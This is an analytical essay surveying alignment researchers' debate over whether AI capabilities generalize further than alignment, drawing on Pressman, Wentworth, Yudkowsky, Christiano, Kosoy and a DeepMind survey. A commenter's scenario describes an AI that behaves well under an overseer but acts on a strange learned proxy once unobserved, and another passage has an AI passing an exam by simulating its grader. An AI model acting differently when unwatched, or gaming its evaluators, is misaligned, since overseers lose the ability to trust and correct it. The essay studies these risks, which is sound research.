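1. Developers could make models larger or their architectures more efficient, so that a model learns more from the same data. Or they could extend the data, by having a model attempt things slightly beyond its training, keeping the attempts that pass an objective test, and training on those.
2. With better architectures and a fixed set of data, the model has to guess about everything further away. Its guesses about human values will be worse than its guesses about physics and, as in the feedback argument, contact with the world will correct only the mistakes about physics.
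3. Its skills then get far ahead of its values, in a single step that nobody can inspect.
4. If developers extend the data instead, the model reaches new territory in many small steps, and each step produces text that people can read. They can intervene when the text starts to go wrong.
5. People then supply the correction that Yudkowsky thinks reality does not, and alignment keeps up with capabilities.

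This turns the claim into a forecast about engineering, which is easier to check than a general statement about minds. Since Pressman wrote, developers have come to rely heavily on data that models generate, particularly in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. But the argument also requires people to notice flaws in the data. If one example in 10,000 teaches something bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 in every round, and still recognize the bad one.

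Pressman himself raised another difficulty, which is that an AI that starts from human language and then improves by proving theorems will train on a growing share of theorems, which contain nothing about what people enjoy or care about. If each round adds as many theorems as there was original human writing, that writing makes up only a tenth of the data after nine rounds, even though every theorem would pass inspection. Values might need much more supervision than mathematics does. If so, an AI that only wants to solve mathematics would outcompete AIs that also care about other things. The OpenAI experiment in which 5% of the data rewarded good conduct gives some hope that a small share is enough.

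Even on Pressman's account, extending the data makes the claim false only if values are fairly easy to learn. He expected values to be about as easy to learn as human language. He was less sure that a model would represent good outcomes precisely enough to reject a bad plan that happened to score very well. He suspected that real agents avoid this problem because they get constant feedback, but said he could not yet state the solution rigorously.

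### Wentworth's difference from Yudkowsky

John Wentworth prefers to look for a "delta", a small difference between two people's beliefs that explains most of their other disagreements. He compares the two people to computer programs that are identical except for one setting, which is 5 in one and 0.3 in the other. The programs could produce very different results, and finding that setting would be more useful than arguing about each result.

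In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that his disagreement with Yudkowsky rested on the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thought that Yudkowsky basically rejected it, and that Yudkowsky expected AI to think in concepts completely unlike human ones, at least where it matters. Wentworth said that if he changed his mind about this, he would consider a 99% chance of doom entirely reasonable. He gave Yudkowsky's side a probability of about 10–20%.

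The claim follows fairly directly from that setting. If an AI has no close equivalent of "human" or "help", its goals can only approximate people's wishes, and will fail to match them somewhere outside training. Its predictions can remain excellent, because its alien concepts may be better than ours for prediction. For Wentworth, then, the deeper disagreement would be about whether an AI's concepts differ from ours.

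In a reply, Yudkowsky partly accepted the diagnosis. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expected bigger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, people call something easy to understand when it takes them little effort, and an AI might have nothing like effort. He thought corrigibility and human values were such concepts. He also doubted that current methods could robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intended, even if the AI had a suitable concept, and guessed that "more of the disagreement lies here."

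That second doubt is close to the acquisition reading. But Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to reliably point an AI at a target either, so he and Yudkowsky could hardly disagree much about it. He placed his hopes in other methods, such as finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and giving it a new target. *The Plan* (2025), his annual update, still describes looking through an AI's internal concepts for a good target. He thought the doubt about training did separate him from Quintin Pope and was why he was "nowhere near as optimistic". So the claim can be a crux between Wentworth and Pope even if it isn't one between Wentworth and Yudkowsky.

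Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's example a year and a half later, in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought it obvious that an AI would not use the concept "easy to understand" internally the way a person does, and had at first wondered why anyone would think this relevant. The concept might still help an AI predict people.

### A model that thinks in quantum fields

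One reader could not see how concepts could be the problem. The reader thought an AI that talks to people and reasons about them must understand human concepts, so it could surely translate instructions into its own terms.

In his reply, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic quantities of modern physics. It simulates every particle in people but never uses the concept of a person. It could still pass an exam by simulating the grader and giving whatever answer the grader would mark as correct. Nobody expects to build such an AI, and Wentworth was defending a view he considers unlikely. The example only shows that an AI could be extremely capable, even at dealing with people, without using human concepts.

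The reader suggested asking it to run a company in a way that people would accept after a lot of deliberation. The commenter dxu, who had also argued with Cannell about evolution, explained how this could go wrong:

1. In training, a human overseer judges what the AI does, and training rewards the AI for matching those judgements.
2. While the overseer is there, the AI can predict that person's reactions perfectly, so its idea of what people accept stays tied to something real.
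3. After release, the AI acts in places where no overseer is present, or where the situation is too complex for one to follow. There is no longer a real reaction to predict.
4. The AI falls back on a stand-in for the overseer that it learned in training. The stand-in matched the real person there, but it consists of patterns in quantum fields and may give very strange answers elsewhere.
5. The AI's predictions about the physical world are as good as ever.

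The last two steps amount to the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, though dxu didn't use the slogan. Another commenter took this to mean that the AI "might fail to generalize", and asked whether progress on generalization would help. Dxu preferred the word "malgeneralization", reasoning that the AI generalizes perfectly well, but not in the way people want. Dxu also thought that no experiment could reproduce the problem, because it arises when the experimenters are absent.

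The other commenter made two good objections. A model that learned to predict a philosopher's books would have had a lot of practice extracting the philosopher's opinions from quantum fields, so those opinions might not be strange for it to represent. The commenter also pointed out that the absence of an overseer is separate from the problem of alien concepts. The teenage driver has the same concepts as the parent and still speeds when the parent is away, so human-like concepts would not be enough to ensure good behavior without an overseer.

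The disagreement therefore rests only partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, capabilities very likely do generalize further than alignment, at least on the acquisition reading, but if it is true, the question remains open. The hypothesis matters more to some people than others. One commenter who rejects it wrote that accepting it would make them more optimistic about aligning a single AI. Another was not sure that it was clear enough to be true or false.

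### Lists and maps of cruxes

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) is a diagram of the hypotheses that lead people to different views on alignment. Its notes cover 15 hypotheses, and the claim is not one of them. One of the closest is that corrigibility has a "broad basin", meaning that a roughly corrigible AI will correct its remaining flaws. Another is that a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to anticipate, and here Cottier and Shah mention the difficulty of making AI robust in situations unlike its training. They also left out some premises that they thought the field accepted. One of these was the complexity of human values, which people now use to argue for the claim.

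The diagram omits the claim, which fits the idea that it was an unstated crux in 2019. Two years after helping to draw the diagram, Shah still needed a long conversation to get Yudkowsky to state the claim. But the diagram was not meant to be complete, and the slogan was not yet in common use.

Paul Christiano listed a similar claim among his 19 agreements with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that an AI will learn how the world works, and what its actions will cause, more robustly than it will learn a habit like being nice. He thought that even an AI trained to imitate someone trying to be nice would be more likely to end up imitating the physical process that produced its data. One commenter who agreed with nearly everything else on the list wanted to know how the AI was trained before accepting this.

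Among Christiano's 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky, most that bear on the claim are about the transition. Christiano expected developers to keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increased, so its alignment would never have to survive a drastic leap. He also thought Yudkowsky's points about generalization were often roughly right, but too sloppy to support several steps of inference. For instance, if each of an argument's five steps has an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 33% chance. Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore agree on much of the acquisition reading while disagreeing about the transition reading.

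In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, put the speed of AI progress first among the sources of these disagreements. She listed the dispute about a drastic leap among those that depend on it, so in her view part of the disagreement about the claim rests on a forecast of how smoothly capabilities will grow. Another source she named, which does not depend on speed, is that nobody understands how deep learning generalizes. She thought the usual informal reasoning about generalization relies on an idealized mathematical model that real neural networks do not follow. If she is right, it is premature to be confident in either the claim or its reverse.

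### The DeepMind survey

No large survey of AI safety researchers appears to have included the claim, but one small survey did. In August 2022, Vika Krakovna published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members of the team rated the items on Yudkowsky's list from "agree" to "disagree". The summary of item 21 read "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." The team counted it among the most controversial items.

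| Item on Yudkowsky's list | How the team classed it |
| --- | --- |
| 8: Skills at wanted tasks carry over to unwanted ones | Most agreement |
| 16: Training on a goal does not produce an AI that pursues it | Most agreement |
| 18: No reliable signal shows whether an output is aligned | Most agreement |
| 23: Corrigibility conflicts with planning for results | Most agreement |
| 15: Fast capability gains may break alignment | Most controversial |
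| 21: Capabilities generalize further than alignment | Most controversial |
| 22: Intelligence has a simple core, but alignment does not | Most controversial |
| 33: AI thinks in alien concepts | Most controversial |

The team mostly accepted several of the main premises for the claim but split over the claim itself (item 21), possibly because it reads like a statement about a transition that some members doubted would happen. One respondent agreed with the item and thought it resembled items 8 and 15. Another mostly agreed that capabilities generalize further than alignment by default, but was hopeful because people seem able to generalize their own alignment. A third, commenting on item 10, asked why developers would rely on alignment carrying over to dangerous situations when they could train for those situations directly.

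The team also drew up seven cruxes from the most controversial items, but the claim was not among them. The cruxes included whether capabilities would increase smoothly, whether AI would be useful for alignment before it became good at deception, and how hard it would be to avoid AI that pursues results by any means. The team may have left the claim out because they had broken it into questions that were easier to investigate, or because the members who accepted it didn't think it changed much.

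The ratings don't show which of these explanations is right. Krakovna noted that people often agreed with an argument but not with what it implied about risk, and that it would have been better to rate the two separately. Only ratings of the implications for risk would bear on whether something is a crux. Eight colleagues at one company are also too few to represent the field. Even if they were a random sample, a four-to-four split would be consistent with anywhere from about 16% to 84% of all researchers agreeing. Krakovna later wrote that she had hoped other groups would run the survey, but that none seemed to have done so.

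### Who gets to name the crux

An "unstated crux" may sometimes be one that people attribute to an opponent. Pressman wrote that Soares's "implicit model" was that better architectures matter most. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expected an AI to master fields like physics and bioengineering, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. But he did not say that a better architecture would cause this, and the gains outside training that he described to Hebbar don't fit either of Pressman's routes very well.

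Wentworth said he was not trying to pass an "Intellectual Turing Test", which means describing an opponent's view so well that nobody can tell you don't hold it. A commenter who thought they understood Yudkowsky's view still said that Wentworth's description did not match it. Another, who used to work at MIRI, remembered being less optimistic about concepts than Yudkowsky, who had expected an AI to keep a stable idea of carbon atoms in diamond as it learned more physics. Wentworth had also traced the disagreement to the subject of his own research, where he was likely to look first.

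Yudkowsky also rejected part of Kosoy's description, which had grouped him with people who favour solving alignment on paper. He replied that theory would not work either, and that people cannot solve the problem by adjusting AIs too weak to be dangerous and hoping their good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. This correction restated the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, although Kosoy had described his view in other terms. His reply to Wentworth had moved towards the claim as well. Yudkowsky, at least, makes the claim himself rather than only having it attributed to him by critics.

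He could still be wrong about his own reasons. Dxu has elsewhere traced disagreements like these to intuitive priors, the beliefs people hold before hearing any argument, and thinks that arguments seldom change them. Christiano similarly thought that much of Yudkowsky's list rested on intuitions rather than arguments he could state. Someone who had debated Yudkowsky recalled that he often mentioned how hard these ideas were to explain. Zvi Mowshowitz said that *The Crux List*, his catalogue of questions about AI risk, is so long partly because people have very different intuitions and models.

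People with different priors can stay far apart even if both reason well. Suppose one person thinks the claim is 10% likely and another 90%, and both see evidence three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. They should move to 25% and about 96%, which narrows the gap between them only from 80 to 71 percentage points. Argument can still be useful despite different priors. A commenter on Wentworth's post mentioned that Alex Turner once expected AI to kill everyone by default and no longer does.

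Other participants' accounts have changed less. Shah was undecided when he debated Yudkowsky in 2021. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, when he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophically bad goals arise by default, but he thought the suggestive arguments were enough to justify a significant effort to prevent them.

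Participants who give different reasons may also agree about the evidence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current models as pretty well aligned, and its author thought the choice between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person would be close. An optimist could say the same, but the author worries about situations that people cannot check, so more good behaviour from today's models would probably not remove the worry.

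A premise can also go unstated in public because people who doubt it worry about the reaction, even if they know exactly what it is. After Christiano published his list, a commenter said they had privately written a similar one when Yudkowsky's came out, including the complaint about sloppy reasoning on generalization. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been worried about how others would react until Christiano spoke up.
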